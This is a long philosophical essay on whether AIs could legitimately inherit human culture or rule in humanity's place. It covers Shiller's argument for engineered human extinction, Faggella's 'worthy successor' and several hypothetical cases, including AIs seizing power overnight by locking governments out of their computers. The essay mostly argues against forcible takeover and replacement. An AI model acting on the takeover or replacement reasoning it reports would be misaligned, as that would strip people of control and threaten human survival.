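An older experiment suggests one reason why results vary. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes how researchers showed people Airbnb profiles written by humans and said that an AI had written some of them. This lowered trust in the hosts only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. If the penalty depends on comparison with human work, it might shrink in a world where AIs made nearly everything. People's present dislike of AI art would then be weak evidence of how later generations would feel.

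The penalty need not be a prejudice, even though changing the label changes nothing in the picture. A widow who discovered that a neighbour had forged her husband's last letter would value it much less, even if the wording was exactly what he would have written, because she had valued it as a message from him to her. We can enjoy most works without such a connection, including many songs and buildings whose makers we don't know, but practices often depend on one. If a family stays at home and sends hired mourners instead, something has gone wrong with the funeral, even if the mourners weep more convincingly than the family would. AIs could therefore take over our concerts more easily than our funerals, at least unless they were able to miss the person who died.

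### A community across generations

In *Why Posterity Matters*, the political theorist Avner de-Shalit argues that communities extend into the future, and that anyone who accepts duties to a community's present members should accept duties to those who will live long after us. The philosopher Norman Care had objected that we can't have a communal bond with people who can never do anything for us. De-Shalit replies that people baptise their children as their ancestors did, open parliaments with old ceremonies, and honour soldiers who died before most of the mourners were born.

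In his theory, a community lasts through *cultural interaction* and *moral similarity*. Cultural interaction happens when later people read, reinterpret and argue with what earlier people left. Moral similarity requires only a common framework for argument, not Golding's shared conception of the good. As the connection weakens over the generations, so does our duty to provide for later people, though we must never do them serious harm.

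AIs could easily manage the reading. Someone who finishes a book a week for sixty years will read about 3,000 books, and a language model trains on far more text than that. But de-Shalit also requires members to be free to examine the community's values and then try to change them or leave. A model that couldn't doubt Bach's greatness wouldn't be a member in this sense, while one that might stop admiring Bach, and could explain why, would come much closer. So if AIs are members of our culture in this sense, we can't have a guarantee that they will keep it.

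Membership also wouldn't be enough to make AIs heirs to the whole world. Joining a chess club entitles someone to enter its tournaments, but not to run it. De-Shalit's theory could show that we owe AIs a share in what we leave behind, as we owe one to our grandchildren, without showing that they should have any authority over the other members.

In "Identity and Obligation in a Transgenerational Polity", extracted by God and the Good Life, the Australian philosopher Janna Thompson argues that political societies outlive their members and make agreements that later generations must honour. In 2015, for example, the British government paid off bonds that earlier governments had issued to pay for the First World War. Thompson bases these duties on *lifetime-transcending interests*, meaning interests in things that happened before we were born or will happen after we die. Her example is Aunt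 Mabel, a devout Christian who wants a church burial with all her organs intact. Mabel's only surviving relative is an atheist who believes organs should go to people who need them. Thompson thinks he should still bury her as she wished, because he wants his own survivors to respect his wish to be a donor.

AIs could clearly do what this relative does. They could carry out wills, look after cemeteries and pay old debts without enjoying hymns. It is less certain that they would share his reason for doing it. An AI that expected to last forever would have little to ask of its successors, but one that expected a newer model to replace it might care a good deal about how its successors treated the wishes of those who came before them.

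Thompson also imagines a city whose earlier inhabitants preserved its historic buildings for posterity. The present generation prefers shopping malls and knocks the old buildings down. She thinks this harms later people even if they never miss the buildings, because they lose the chance to value them. Philosophy Talk's *Intergenerational Obligations and the Rope of Lives* takes the opposite view, that heirs may do what they like with an inheritance. It argues that if our ancestors were slaveholders and marauders, we don't owe it to them to carry on in the same spirit. That is right about slavery, but Thompson asks us to honour only morally legitimate demands. By her standard, AIs would be doing well if they maintained our cathedrals but didn't keep our prejudices.

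### Finishing what the dead began

Scheffler asks how you would feel if you knew that you would live a normal lifespan but an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Most people would be horrified, and he thinks many would also lose interest in what they were doing. Cancer researchers, for example, would see little point in continuing their research. He then turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* to separate this reaction from grief for people who would die young. In the novel, humans have been infertile for twenty-five years. Everyone alive can still reach old age, yet society sinks into apathy. Scheffler concludes that in some ways we care more that strangers will live after us than that we ourselves will survive.

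Suppose the last generation in James's story knows that AIs will take over when it is gone, and that the AIs will be curious about what they find. The mathematician could get back to work, because somebody would use her theorems. A composer might carry on if he thought the AIs would listen. The cancer researcher would still have only the last humans to cure, and a man who had spent his life keeping a village alive would have no consolation. AIs could fill the role of future people for some of our projects, but not for those that aim at human welfare.

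Scheffler also points out that people like to imagine being at home in the future. If friends or a tradition will outlast us, he says, the future seems more like a party we had to leave early than a gathering of strangers. Traditions make us custodians of values that later people will share. AIs could give us some of this comfort if they took up our traditions, but not if they merely stored our records.

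The philosopher Agnes Callard worries that this way of finding meaning is a pyramid scheme. In *Future Generations*, a recorded conversation with Robin Hanson, she argues that there must be a last generation. If its members' lives have no meaning because nobody follows them, then the generation before was working for people whose lives were meaningless, and so on back to us. AI successors would only postpone the problem, since they won't last forever either. Hanson replies that people might want human history to be long enough to amount to something grand, which is an achievable goal. Callard's argument works only if *all* the value of a life comes from what happens later. That seems too strong, since a good dinner with friends is worth having even if the restaurant closes for good next week.

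Jonathan Knutzen's *Unfinished Business* (2023) offers a different account of what we would lose by dying out. It separates *perpetuation-value*, the value of keeping a good thing going, from *progress-value*, the value of getting nearer to a worthwhile goal. For Knutzen, art has only perpetuation-value because it has no goal to complete. He quotes Picasso's supposed remark on leaving the cave at Lascaux, that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. Science does have a goal, a systematic understanding of nature. Knutzen compares it to a relay race lasting many lifetimes, in which the early runners share in a victory they don't live to see.

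Knutzen is writing about humans, but on his account AIs look better suited to science than to anything else in our culture. If they started from our results and had the same aim, they would be carrying on the same project, and a proof that a human began would be just as complete if an AI finished it a century later. It is less clear that humanity would have achieved that aim. If the final theory of physics were too hard for any human to follow, our understanding of nature would have stopped where the last human physicist stopped. AIs that explained what they could to humans would do more to complete humanity's own project than AIs that only found the answer.

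Progress-value also ends when a project is finished. If AIs completed physics in twenty years, progress-value would give no further reason to keep doing physics or for history to continue. Knutzen accepts this, since he thinks extinction would be bad for several reasons and claims to have found only one of them. He also suggests that a project may give the future meaning only if enough of the people involved find it meaningful. Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, develops the comparison with individual lives and argues that it leads to quite different reasons for preventing extinction than Knutzen's. For AIs, the comparison raises the problem of imitation again. AIs that did physics only because we had told them to might finish it without anyone finding it worth doing.

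Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue that causing our own extinction would wrong earlier people who gave their lives for posterity, by making their sacrifices less worthwhile. AI heirs would only partly preserve the worth of those sacrifices. A soldier might be pleased to hear that machines would still read Homer, but he died so that his grandchildren could be free.

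### Art that we couldn't follow

Part of the appeal of a shared culture is its familiarity, which shouldn't count. Hanson describes a family that has run a grocery for ten generations, but whose children decide to go into software. The parents may be sad, but most of us would think them foolish to disown the children. If AIs replaced Bach with equally good music of their own, we would have no better grounds for complaint than those parents.

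Humans would have a stronger complaint if AIs destroyed things that people value and still use than if AIs merely didn't share their tastes. Scheffler thinks it is natural to want the particular things we value to last, not just for the world to contain something equally good. A man who loves his dog won't exchange it for a slightly better one. His love gives him a reason to keep the dog and gives others a reason not to hurt it, but it doesn't oblige them to love it too. AIs could likewise respect our attachments without sharing them.

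The robots in Alexander's optimistic story make art that would mean as little to us as *Ulysses* would to a caveman. We might not be able to tell it from noise, so we couldn't use it as evidence of what their minds were like. It could still belong to our inheritance. Joyce based *Ulysses* on the *Odyssey*, which grew out of older songs, so a line of people learning from other people leads back from Joyce towards the caveman. The caveman would also recognise some of what happens in the book. One chapter follows a group of Dubliners to a friend's burial, and humans have been burying their dead for around 100,000 years. If he could watch the funeral, he would know what it was. If the robots still marked the permanent loss of one of their own, we might understand them in the same way.

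### Conquerors with good taste

When the Roman general Sulla took Athens in 86 BC, his soldiers killed many people. According to Plutarch, he eventually stopped the killing after praising the ancient Athenians, and said he would spare the living for the sake of the dead. He also took home a library that contained works by Aristotle. Sulla's admiration for Greek culture saved lives, which is a good reason to prefer a cultured conqueror to an ignorant one, but it gave him no right to the city or the library. Similarly, the AIs in Case B seize power by force but care for human culture. That is a reason to prefer them to AIs that don't, but it gives them no right to rule on the day they take over.

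The following centuries are harder to judge, and China under the Qing dynasty is a good test. In 1644 rebels captured Beijing and the last Ming emperor to rule there hanged himself. The Manchus, a people from the north-east, entered China with the help of a Ming general and claimed to be avenging the emperor. In 1645 their troops massacred the people of Yangzhou, and the new government ordered Chinese men to shave the front of their heads and wear a Manchu queue or die. But it also revived the Ming system of choosing officials by examination in the Confucian classics. In 1684 the Kangxi emperor visited Confucius's home town and bowed to the ground to honour him.

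In 1728 a scholar named Zeng Jing tried to start a rebellion against China's Manchu rulers, partly on the ground that they were barbarians. The Yongzheng emperor replied with a book arguing that Heaven gives the right to rule to whoever is virtuous, and that two of the sages Confucians most admired had been born among barbarians. This argument was strong against Confucians, who already believed that a dynasty could lose its right to rule through bad government. But it made the emperor's own right depend on ruling well. Knowing the classics mattered because he could learn from them how to rule well, and his subjects could judge him by them. The emperor spared Zeng, but his son executed Zeng and recalled the book.

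Historians disagree about how Chinese the Manchus became. Ping-ti Ho argued in 1967 that the Qing succeeded largely because they adopted Chinese institutions and Confucian ideas so thoroughly. Evelyn Rawski challenged this in 1996, arguing that they succeeded because they remained distinct from the Chinese and could use their ties with other Inner Asian peoples to build an empire far larger than the Ming's. The emperors were Confucian monarchs to the Chinese, khans to the Mongols and patrons of Buddhism to the Tibetans. Ho replied in 1998 that ties with Inner Asia didn't contradict his view, since a small minority could never have governed hundreds of millions of Chinese without largely adopting Chinese methods. Mark Elliott later showed how hard the emperors worked to keep the Manchus separate, with their own garrison quarters and military organisation.

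Both sides can explain the examinations, but they disagree mainly about whether the emperors sincerely believed in Confucianism or were using it. The same doubt would arise about an AI government that quoted Confucius in Beijing and Shakespeare in London. Perhaps subjects needn't resolve it. An emperor who kept to Confucian standards of government for sixty years gave people most of what they wanted from a sincere Confucian. The difference would show when the standards became inconvenient. In the 1770s and 1780s, the Qianlong emperor's scholars compiled a library of about 3,500 Chinese works. Meanwhile, his officials destroyed more than 2,000 others, many of them because they insulted the Manchus or their forebears. AIs that looked after our culture would have the same power to decide which parts survived.

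The Chinese gave no single answer. When the Taiping rebels tried to overthrow the Qing in the 1850s, the Chinese official Zeng Guofan raised an army against them and called on educated men to defend the teachings of Confucius. For people like him, the Manchus had become the guardians of Chinese civilisation. But in 1911 revolutionaries were still calling the Manchus foreign usurpers and reprinting accounts of the 1645 massacre at Yangzhou, and in Xi'an they killed thousands of Manchus. By then the dynasty had lost several wars and was failing by its own standard, so we can't say how much of the anger was about the events of 1645. Adopting Chinese culture made the Qing seem much more legitimate, but any right to rule they acquired must have come from governing acceptably for a long time, which adopting the culture helped make possible.

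### Case E

If the AIs in Case E have a title, it comes from the open invitation, and their indifference to human culture doesn't seem to be a reason to cancel it. George I became king of Great Britain in 1714 under an Act of Parliament. He spoke little English and went back to Hanover whenever he could, but neither fact affected his right to the throne. A shared culture therefore isn't necessary for legitimate rule, and Sulla shows that it isn't sufficient.

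Case E is also easier to accept because humans are still there. They can hold their own funerals, play Bach and keep their promises to relatives, and future humans will exist to give Scheffler's cancer researcher a reason to keep working. The AIs only need to leave them the time, land and concert halls. Since the AIs have human values, they should be willing to do that even for things they find dull, much as a council may protect a chapel that none of its members would enter. If humans died out and these AIs replaced them, the same indifference would be a disaster, because no one would be left to care about any of these things.

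Human culture might not last even if humans survive. The Manchus ruled China for 268 years, and their emperors ordered them to keep up their language, but hardly anyone speaks Manchu as a first language today. Manchu families lived among a far larger population and found Chinese more useful. Humans in Case E would also be a minority, and unlike the Manchus, they wouldn't be in charge. Their children might drop the old songs and holidays for whatever helped them get on among the AIs, even if the AIs didn't forbid anything.

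## Whether conscious, happier or better minds have a claim to replace us

AIs might share our values and our taste in music yet feel nothing. Or they might feel far more than we do and lead longer, happier and kinder lives. Some people think unfeeling AIs could never be anyone's heirs. Others think that if we could make happier and kinder minds than ours, we ought to make way for them.

In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander lists consciousness first among the traits he hopes a successor would have. He admits that this sounds fuzzy and mystical, but he thinks it would be a loss, "maybe a total loss", if consciousness disappeared from the universe forever. He says that, if we are lucky, anything clever enough to outcompete us will also be conscious. As an example of the alternative, he cites Peter Watts's novel *Blindsight*, in which humans meet aliens that are far more intelligent than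 they are but have no inner life.

### Rule by AIs that feel nothing

In Case F, humans openly invite AIs that feel nothing to take the lead, and live on as a free minority. The people in that world still have experiences, but its leaders have none. This may be less strange than it sounds, since companies, courts and central banks already have power over us, and few people think a central bank has feelings of its own. But every institution so far has had people inside it who could feel ashamed and refuse to go on. On the night of 9 November 1989, Harald Jäger, a border officer in East Berlin, opened his gate to the crowd without orders. The AIs in Case F would have to do such things from their values alone, without feeling shame. They have human values by assumption, so perhaps they would, but people deciding on a real invitation couldn't take that for granted.

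These AIs would be more like trustees, who control property for somebody else's benefit, than ordinary heirs. A trustee needs authority and competence, and neither seems to require feelings. The AIs in Case F could therefore hold their position legitimately, with humans as the beneficiaries. In one respect this arrangement is even easier to accept than Case A, because humans who wanted to withdraw the invitation could switch off an unfeeling AI without wronging it, whereas conscious AIs that had governed well for a century would lose their lives.

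A trust also needs beneficiaries, and if humans died out in Case F there would be none. Everything might keep running, but it would make no difference to the AIs whether it ran well.

Some philosophers would still prefer that world to an empty one. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) want artificial successors only as a fallback. They borrow the philosopher Guy Kahane's argument that a thing matters in proportion to its share of the value around it. If there is no other life in the universe, all the value there is may be here, so we should try hard to prevent our extinction. But climate change or an incurable virus might one day make our extinction unavoidable, and humanoid robots could then carry on some of what is best in us.

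Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot to learn her sick daughter's ways so well that it can take the girl's place if she dies. Their robots would study particular people, store those people's memories as stories, pictures and sounds, and leave out their antisocial tendencies. An algorithm would choose which people and traits to copy, because they doubt that voters could agree. They suggest that people might vote to let the algorithm decide.

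They expect such robots would probably not be conscious, and concede that part of the world's value would disappear with us. But the robots could keep acquiring knowledge and behaving well, as Klara does when, for the girl's sake, she gives up a component she needs. The robots might even restart life from chemicals, or speed up the evolution of simple organisms until beings like us existed again.

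Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, doubts that knowledge and good behaviour would be worth much if nobody experienced anything. Few of us, he suggests, would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even one who played the piano superbly or finished an ambitious novel that nobody would ever consciously read. He imagines a world full of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, each advancing its field with no one to notice. It is hard to say what would be lost if they all stopped. Robots that could restart life would still be valuable, as long as conscious beings eventually benefited.

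Erler also considers whether we could survive the extinction of our species. According to a popular theory, a later person is you if enough of your memories, beliefs and desires carry over. If those are only patterns of information processing, a robot that feels nothing could have them, and you would live on as that robot. He finds this coherent but unpersuasive.

His practical objection is that the effort would be better spent on preventing extinction. For instance, a network of friendly AIs strong enough to protect our successors from a hostile superintelligence should be able to protect us too. But he concedes that having no fallback might be irresponsible. The plan has an advantage over most forms of successionism in that the robots take nothing from humans, who are already dying from another cause.

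### Telling which AIs are conscious

Erler thinks the case for making successors would be much stronger if we could assume they were conscious. But nobody can yet establish which AIs are. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, write that we don't know what consciousness is, what it does, which entities have it or how to test for it. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that consciousness depends on our being living organisms, so computation alone may not be enough. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the current path, but would become more plausible if AIs became more like brains or living things.

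Living organisms are distinguished by constantly maintaining and rebuilding themselves, which biologists call *autopoiesis*. Some people who doubt that AI can be conscious think consciousness requires it. In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, Schwitzgebel answers that he doesn't see why it would, and that engineers could design a standard AI system to have it anyway. The two sides therefore disagree about which facts would count as evidence of consciousness, and inspecting the machines more closely won't settle that disagreement.

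Questioning the machines doesn't help much either. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed asking an AI about ideas such as reincarnation, out-of-body experiences and swapping bodies, which a being with an inner life should find easy to grasp. Lavazza and Vilaça point out that advanced language models could easily pass unless their training prevented it. Their answers, like praise for Bach, may only repeat what people have written. We would learn more by testing a machine that had never seen human writing, but language models are trained almost entirely on it.

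Doubt about whether AIs are conscious might not stop someone who wanted to replace us. Suppose a world of AIs would be worth twenty times as much as ours if they were conscious, and nothing if they weren't. Anyone who just multiplied values by probabilities would prefer the AIs once the chance that they were conscious rose above 5%. At 6%, that person would accept a 94% chance of replacing humanity with something worthless. The calculation leaves out the option of waiting. If a century of research could establish whether the AIs were conscious, their world would start a hundred years late and might still last for billions of years.

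### One mind or many

Alexander would also be more willing to accept AIs that were clearly distinct individuals. In a sense they already are, since millions of copies of a model like GPT run at once, but he isn't sure whether a society of them would be more like a nation or a hive mind. Anyone who wants to fill the universe with happy lives needs to know how to count them. Human minds are easy to count because each has its own body, but if a million copies of an AI had the same pleasant daydream, it is unclear whether that would be a million pleasant experiences or one.

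Friendship, justice and forgiveness all need at least two people, so a world with a single mind in it would lack them however happy that mind was. Individuality therefore matters if AIs are to replace us. If humans only transferred control to AIs, they would still have one another, and the main worry would be practical. AIs with separate judgement might include a few that noticed a mistake the rest had missed, while identical copies would tend to make the same mistake. That is a good reason to invite many AIs rather than one, but it wouldn't make an invitation to one invalid. In 1810, for example, Sweden's parliament chose a single French marshal, Jean-Baptiste Bernadotte, as heir to the throne, and his descendants still hold it.

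### Shiller's argument for extinction

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that if we learned to make AIs that were conscious, distinct and much happier than we are, we should arrange our own extinction. He assumes, first, that we will be able to make artificial minds like natural ones in every way that matters morally, able to fall in love, feel joy and write novels about self-doubt. He also assumes that we can fairly easily make them without our defects. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they made anyone happy, so we grow old and ill, want things we can't have, and treat one another cruelly.

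Shiller's moral premise, the *Future Beneficence Principle*, is that we ought to make a fairly small sacrifice when it would make life much better for future generations, even if different beings would then come to exist. The last clause is needed because our choices affect who is born. If we burned less coal, people would take different jobs, meet different partners and have children at different times. After a century or two, the world would contain entirely different people than if we had burned more. People born into the hotter world couldn't complain that we had made them worse off, because otherwise they wouldn't have existed. Most of us still think it would be wrong to leave them such a world for a small gain of our own. Shiller calls this the *Future Nonmaleficence Principle*, and argues that anyone who accepts it should accept the first principle too.

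Shiller thinks that when our choice decides who will exist, we can't clearly separate harming the future from failing to improve it. This would answer the objection that harming it is worse. Suppose one policy leads to people whose welfare averages 50, and another to different people who average 80. Choosing the first doesn't lower anyone from 80 to 50, and whether it counts as harming or as not helping depends on which policy we regard as normal. He adds that nearly every large policy does some harm in the distant future, so if we counted those harms but not the benefits, we could hardly do anything.

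Shiller argues that land, energy and materials are limited, and would support better lives if they went to artificial beings. He concludes that once we can make such beings efficiently, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and devote our resources to them. He rules out force and suicide. People could have artificial children instead of human ones, or each human generation could be much smaller than the last. He doesn't want to stop anyone from having human children, and leaves open whether replacing ourselves is a duty or just "the good and decent thing". In a footnote, he says it is about as plausible that we should eliminate all animal life too, because there is so much suffering in the wild.

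Shiller answers several objections. If struggle makes life deeper, we can give AIs hardships such as gambling problems or bad luck in love, in whatever amounts are best for them. It would be surprising if the amount of hardship nature gives humans, including diseases like cancer, were already the best one. Some might prefer to perfect humans, but he expects starting afresh to be easier, and human bodies would still need farmland. If variety is valuable, artificial beings could vary more than we do, and we could also keep a few small human communities.

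The argument depends on replacement requiring little sacrifice from us. Shiller thinks the last humans could be quite comfortable, with one another and their artificial offspring for company. But Scheffler's example of worldwide infertility suggests that many people would lose much of their interest in life, and having children is one of the things people want most. Shiller could reply that any loss to a few generations is small compared with an endless utopia. But then his principle could require almost any sacrifice from us. The principle seemed plausible because it required modest sacrifices, such as burning less coal.

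His second assumption looks less safe than it did in 2017. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of our vices, and engineers then have to train those vices out.

Shiller also relies on an analogy with ordinary parents. The philosopher Julian Savulescu holds that parents who can choose between possible children should pick the one likely to have the best life. Shiller extends this to artificial children because he thinks being made of silicon makes no moral difference. By similar reasoning, a couple should raise a stranger's embryo instead of conceiving their own child if a clinic could promise that the stranger's embryo would grow into a happier one. Most couples would refuse, and few of us would call them selfish.

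### Faggella's worthy successor

Dan Faggella, who organised the "Worthy Successor" symposium, is less interested in happiness. His podcast, The Trajectory, asks what path intelligence should take beyond humanity. In the episode *Life Is Bigger Than Humanity*, he talks to the cosmologist Brian Thomas Swimme, whose work starts from the claim that humanity is not the centre of value. Faggella has two main criteria for a worthy successor. It must be conscious, because he thinks consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. It must also be autopoietic, by which he means that it maintains itself and keeps developing new powers and discovering new kinds of value. He calls a thing's whole range of powers its *potentia*, a word he takes from Spinoza. A sea snail has a little potentia, a human has more, and a worthy successor would have vastly more than a human.

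Critics doubt that any single measure like potentia can tell us what is worth having. By one standard definition of complexity, nothing is more complex than random noise, and entropy is highest when everything has dispersed into a cloud of gas. The critics suspect that potentia escapes such refutations only because Faggella made up the measure himself and nobody can calculate it. One reader defended him, arguing that potentia means life growing richer in ways that respect the individuals in it, and that Faggella is asking what kind of process should shape the future. That idea is more attractive, but most of its appeal comes from the respect for individuals, and a being could have great power without respecting individuals.

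Spinoza himself held that everything in nature has as much right as it has power, so big fish eat small ones by natural right. If potentia gave its owner a right to rule, nobody could ever usurp anything, because an AI that seized the world would prove it had enough potentia to deserve it. Faggella can instead claim only that a being's potentia is a reason for us to want it as our successor, but then the being would have to wait until we did want it.

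### The charge of speciesism

People who don't want to be replaced can be accused of speciesism, as Larry Page accused Elon Musk. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous as the name for a bias towards one's own species, which he compared to racism and sexism. Shiller thinks such a bias explains much of the resistance to his conclusion, and asks readers to do their best to set it aside.

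*It's OK to be biased towards humans*, an essay from an online forum, accepts that favouring humans is a bias but denies that the bias is wrong. If we say that humans matter because of some ability, such as reasoning, somebody can build a machine with more of it. We would then have to admit that the machine deserves our place, or deny an ability it plainly has. The essay therefore advises against basing human worth on such an ability. It gives the example of a book of wonderful theorems floating in an empty universe, which would be a worthless lump of carbon because only a reader could make it precious. A commenter pointed out that ranking by intelligence gives terrible results even among humans, since it would excuse a genius for killing a person of average intelligence.

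The essay is less biased than its title suggests. Its author cares about humans for qualities that are hard to define, but that some animals share and friendly aliens might have too. An AI with those qualities should then matter to him for the same reason. So the essay is a good answer to anyone who thinks AIs should replace us because they are clever, but not to Shiller, whose AIs are loving and good-humoured.

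Bernard Williams defended the preference more directly in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published posthumously in 2006. He agreed that humans have no special importance to the universe, but argued that nothing else does either, because the universe has no point of view from which things could matter. We ask how to live from a human point of view, and giving humans a special place in our answer isn't a mistake about the universe. He also rejected the comparison with racism. Racists seldom treat "he's white" as a reason that needs no support, and usually make false claims about people of other races, whereas nearly everyone accepts "she's a human being" as a reason to help a stranger.

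Williams ended with an invasion that is harder to condemn than Alexander's. His aliens are benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted. They know our history and understand us well, and they conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until we are gone. Some humans might find their reasoning convincing. Williams thought the only question left would then be whose side you were on.

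Loyalty can't settle every case. The White Rose students in Munich were right to oppose a government that demanded loyalty to Germany above everything, because of what Germany was doing, and they died for their opposition in 1943. But they wanted Germany to change, not Germans to disappear. Their example therefore doesn't justify siding with Williams's aliens against humanity, even for someone who thinks humanity does comparable wrongs, for instance to animals in factory farms.

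Preferring one's own also doesn't require thinking less of others. A father can spend his savings on his daughter's education without believing that the neighbour's daughter matters less, though he would be wrong to steal the neighbour's savings to pay for it. Similarly, humans may decline to give up their place to AIs and still owe them decent treatment. One successionist replied that AIs could then favour their own kind too, and take everything within reach. The father's example suggests that AIs may favour other AIs with what belongs to them, but may not take what belongs to somebody else.

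### Swapping valuable things for better ones

In "Rescuing Conservatism", the political philosopher G. A. Cohen argues that we have a reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even if we could replace them with something better. People who would exchange anything valuable for something slightly more valuable care only about the amount of value, not about the things themselves. If a museum director burned a good painting whenever doing so would get her another that was 5% better, her collection would improve, but we would wonder whether she cared about the paintings themselves.

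Cohen also cared about things for more personal reasons. He had used the same eraser since becoming a lecturer more than forty years earlier, and he would have hated to lose it, even in exchange for an exact copy. A stranger has a reason to preserve a good painting but not Cohen's eraser, which mattered because it was his. Humans can give both kinds of reason for preserving humanity.

Shiller doesn't consider this reply. He looks for something valuable in humans that artificial beings would lack, finds only that nature produced us, and calls it ad hoc to make that a chief virtue. Cohen's reason doesn't depend on any such quality, since the copy of his eraser lacks nothing except being the one he had used all those years.

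Everyone alive today will die, so what is worth keeping must be humanity rather than its present members. Cohen's view can accommodate this, since an institution can outlast its members, as his Oxford college, All Souls, has done since 1438. A more serious difficulty is that Cohen allowed a large enough gain to outweigh his preference for what exists, and Shiller promises an enormous one. Cohen offered no formula for how much weight the preference deserves, which is a matter of judgement. But AIs would have reason to share Cohen's preference. If designers produced a happier model every ten years, Shiller's principle would require each generation of AIs to make way for the next whenever it could do so at little sacrifice, while Cohen's would give both us and them a reason to keep the old ones.

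In 2026 critics of successionism argued that nobody can describe what is good about a forest so completely that a replacement built from the description would preserve all of it. Love and happiness are presumably harder to describe. In the critics' story, a stranger offers to replace the trees a walker is enjoying with plastic plants and drones that have more of whatever he likes. The walker says he likes how real plants grow and smell, the insects that live in them and the noise they make in the wind. The stranger promises plastic plants with more of all that, and accuses him of depriving future generations.

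Several readers took the stranger's side, or at least objected that plastic made the story too easy. One of them wrote that a better forest might have trees the size of redwoods with natural handholds for climbing, peaches and walnuts, glowing mushrooms to light the paths at night, no ticks, and bears that never attacked anyone. The walker's own forest is also a poor remnant. Loggers have cut down 96% of the old-growth redwoods on America's west coast, and in the east a fungus has nearly wiped out the American chestnut, once one of the most important trees there.

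These readers are right that forests can be improved, and so can people, as vaccination shows. But bringing back the chestnuts would improve a forest that already exists, while Shiller wants to replace humanity with something else. Even the reader who designed the superforest would keep some ordinary forests, because variety is valuable. The comparison also leaves out the people who would be replaced. Trees don't mind what happens to them, and the walker can enjoy the new forest, but if humanity were replaced, no people would be left to enjoy what came next.

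Another reader felt no more attached to humans living ten thousand years from now than to AIs living then. Neither Williams nor Cohen has much to say to someone like that, and perhaps they don't need to. A person who doesn't care whether humanity continues can choose not to have children, but can't make that choice for people who do care.

### A better world and a claim to this one

Even if a world of happy AIs would be much better than ours, that wouldn't entitle them to take ours. Shiller's argument is addressed to humans, and at most it gives us a reason to give them our world. A hospital might do far more good with your savings than you can, but it still has to ask for a donation. AIs that nobody has made yet have a weaker claim than the hospital, since we wrong nobody by not creating them. Shiller rejects force and would let people go on having human children. Even if only a few thousand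 did, his argument would give nobody the right to stop them, and humanity would survive.

Adding up welfare can make insects count for more than humanity. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong combine two claims that many people would find reasonable: that we owe a being concern in proportion to its capacity for feelings such as pleasure and pain, and that many insects have at least a millionth of the average human's capacity. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, so if all of them qualified, they would count for at least as much as ten trillion people, or roughly 1,250 times the human population. They don't say whether we should put insects first or give up one of the claims. But a person could accept both claims, and spend a lifetime protecting insects, without thinking that insects are entitled to take over our cities.

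Conscious AIs that already existed would have stronger claims than ones nobody had made. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also discuss the common view that beings who can deliberate as well as humans deserve at least equal rights. Equal rights would forbid us to enslave or delete such AIs, and forbid them to get rid of us. "At least" allows that superior minds might have superior rights. But most of us don't think greater intelligence entitles someone to take a neighbour's farm, whatever we think about letting wiser people govern.

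Equal rights could still leave us with very little if there were many more AIs than humans. With 8 billion humans and 800 billion AIs, equal shares of land and energy would give humans about 1%. The AIs' makers would have secured the other 99% for them just by creating so many. Someone in the discussion of *It's OK to be biased towards humans* imagined a person simulating a trillion minds designed to suffer unless a particular policy passes, and compared this to stuffing the electorate. A fair rule would require people who create minds to provide for them out of their own share, as we expect parents to do.

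There may also be room for everyone. Forethought suggests a deal in which current values would govern the region of space around us, while distant regions would be used to produce as much value as possible. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so AIs that could build elsewhere might leave us the whole planet and still have almost all of the Sun's energy. Shiller's point about limited resources would still apply while they were confined to the Earth. But if their utopia might last for billions of years, delaying it a few centuries until they could leave would make little difference.

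## Whether legitimacy rests on process or on outcome

Cases A and B differ only in how the AIs come to power, by open invitation in A and by force in B. Suppose the seizure in B killed nobody, so that deaths don't affect the comparison. One night the AIs locked every government out of its own computers, and by morning they were in charge. Someone who thinks the right to rule depends only on how a ruler gained power will accept A and reject B, while someone who thinks it depends only on how well the ruler governs must accept both or reject both.

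### Just steps

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known version of the process view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), although he was mainly discussing property. In his theory, you are entitled to a thing if you justly acquired it when nobody owned it, or if someone who was entitled to it chose to give or sell it to you. If you got it through theft or fraud, the wrong has to be corrected. It doesn't matter who needs the thing most or would use it best. Nozick called such principles *historical* because they make the justice of a holding depend on how it came about.

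Nozick gives the example of the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. A million fans each pay an extra 25 cents to watch him, and he ends the season $250,000 richer. Each fan was entitled to the 25 cents and chose to spend it, so Nozick thinks nobody can complain about the result.

If we treat power in the same way, the AIs in Case A are legitimate as long as humans gave them only power that humans had the right to give. The AIs in Case B are illegitimate however well they govern, just as a thief who restores a stolen car still has to return it.

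The view is less appealing when nobody steals anything. Nozick wrote that "whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just". That would make the AIs in Case C legitimate too, since each small delegation came from someone entitled to make it. Chamberlain's fans didn't decide that he should be rich, but that hardly matters, because each is only 25 cents poorer. A long series of small transfers of power, however, can leave the people who made them unable to decide anything else. Nozick did accept that nobody may own the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes for the water. An AI that had fairly bought all the world's electricity would presumably exceed that limit.

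### Reasons people already have

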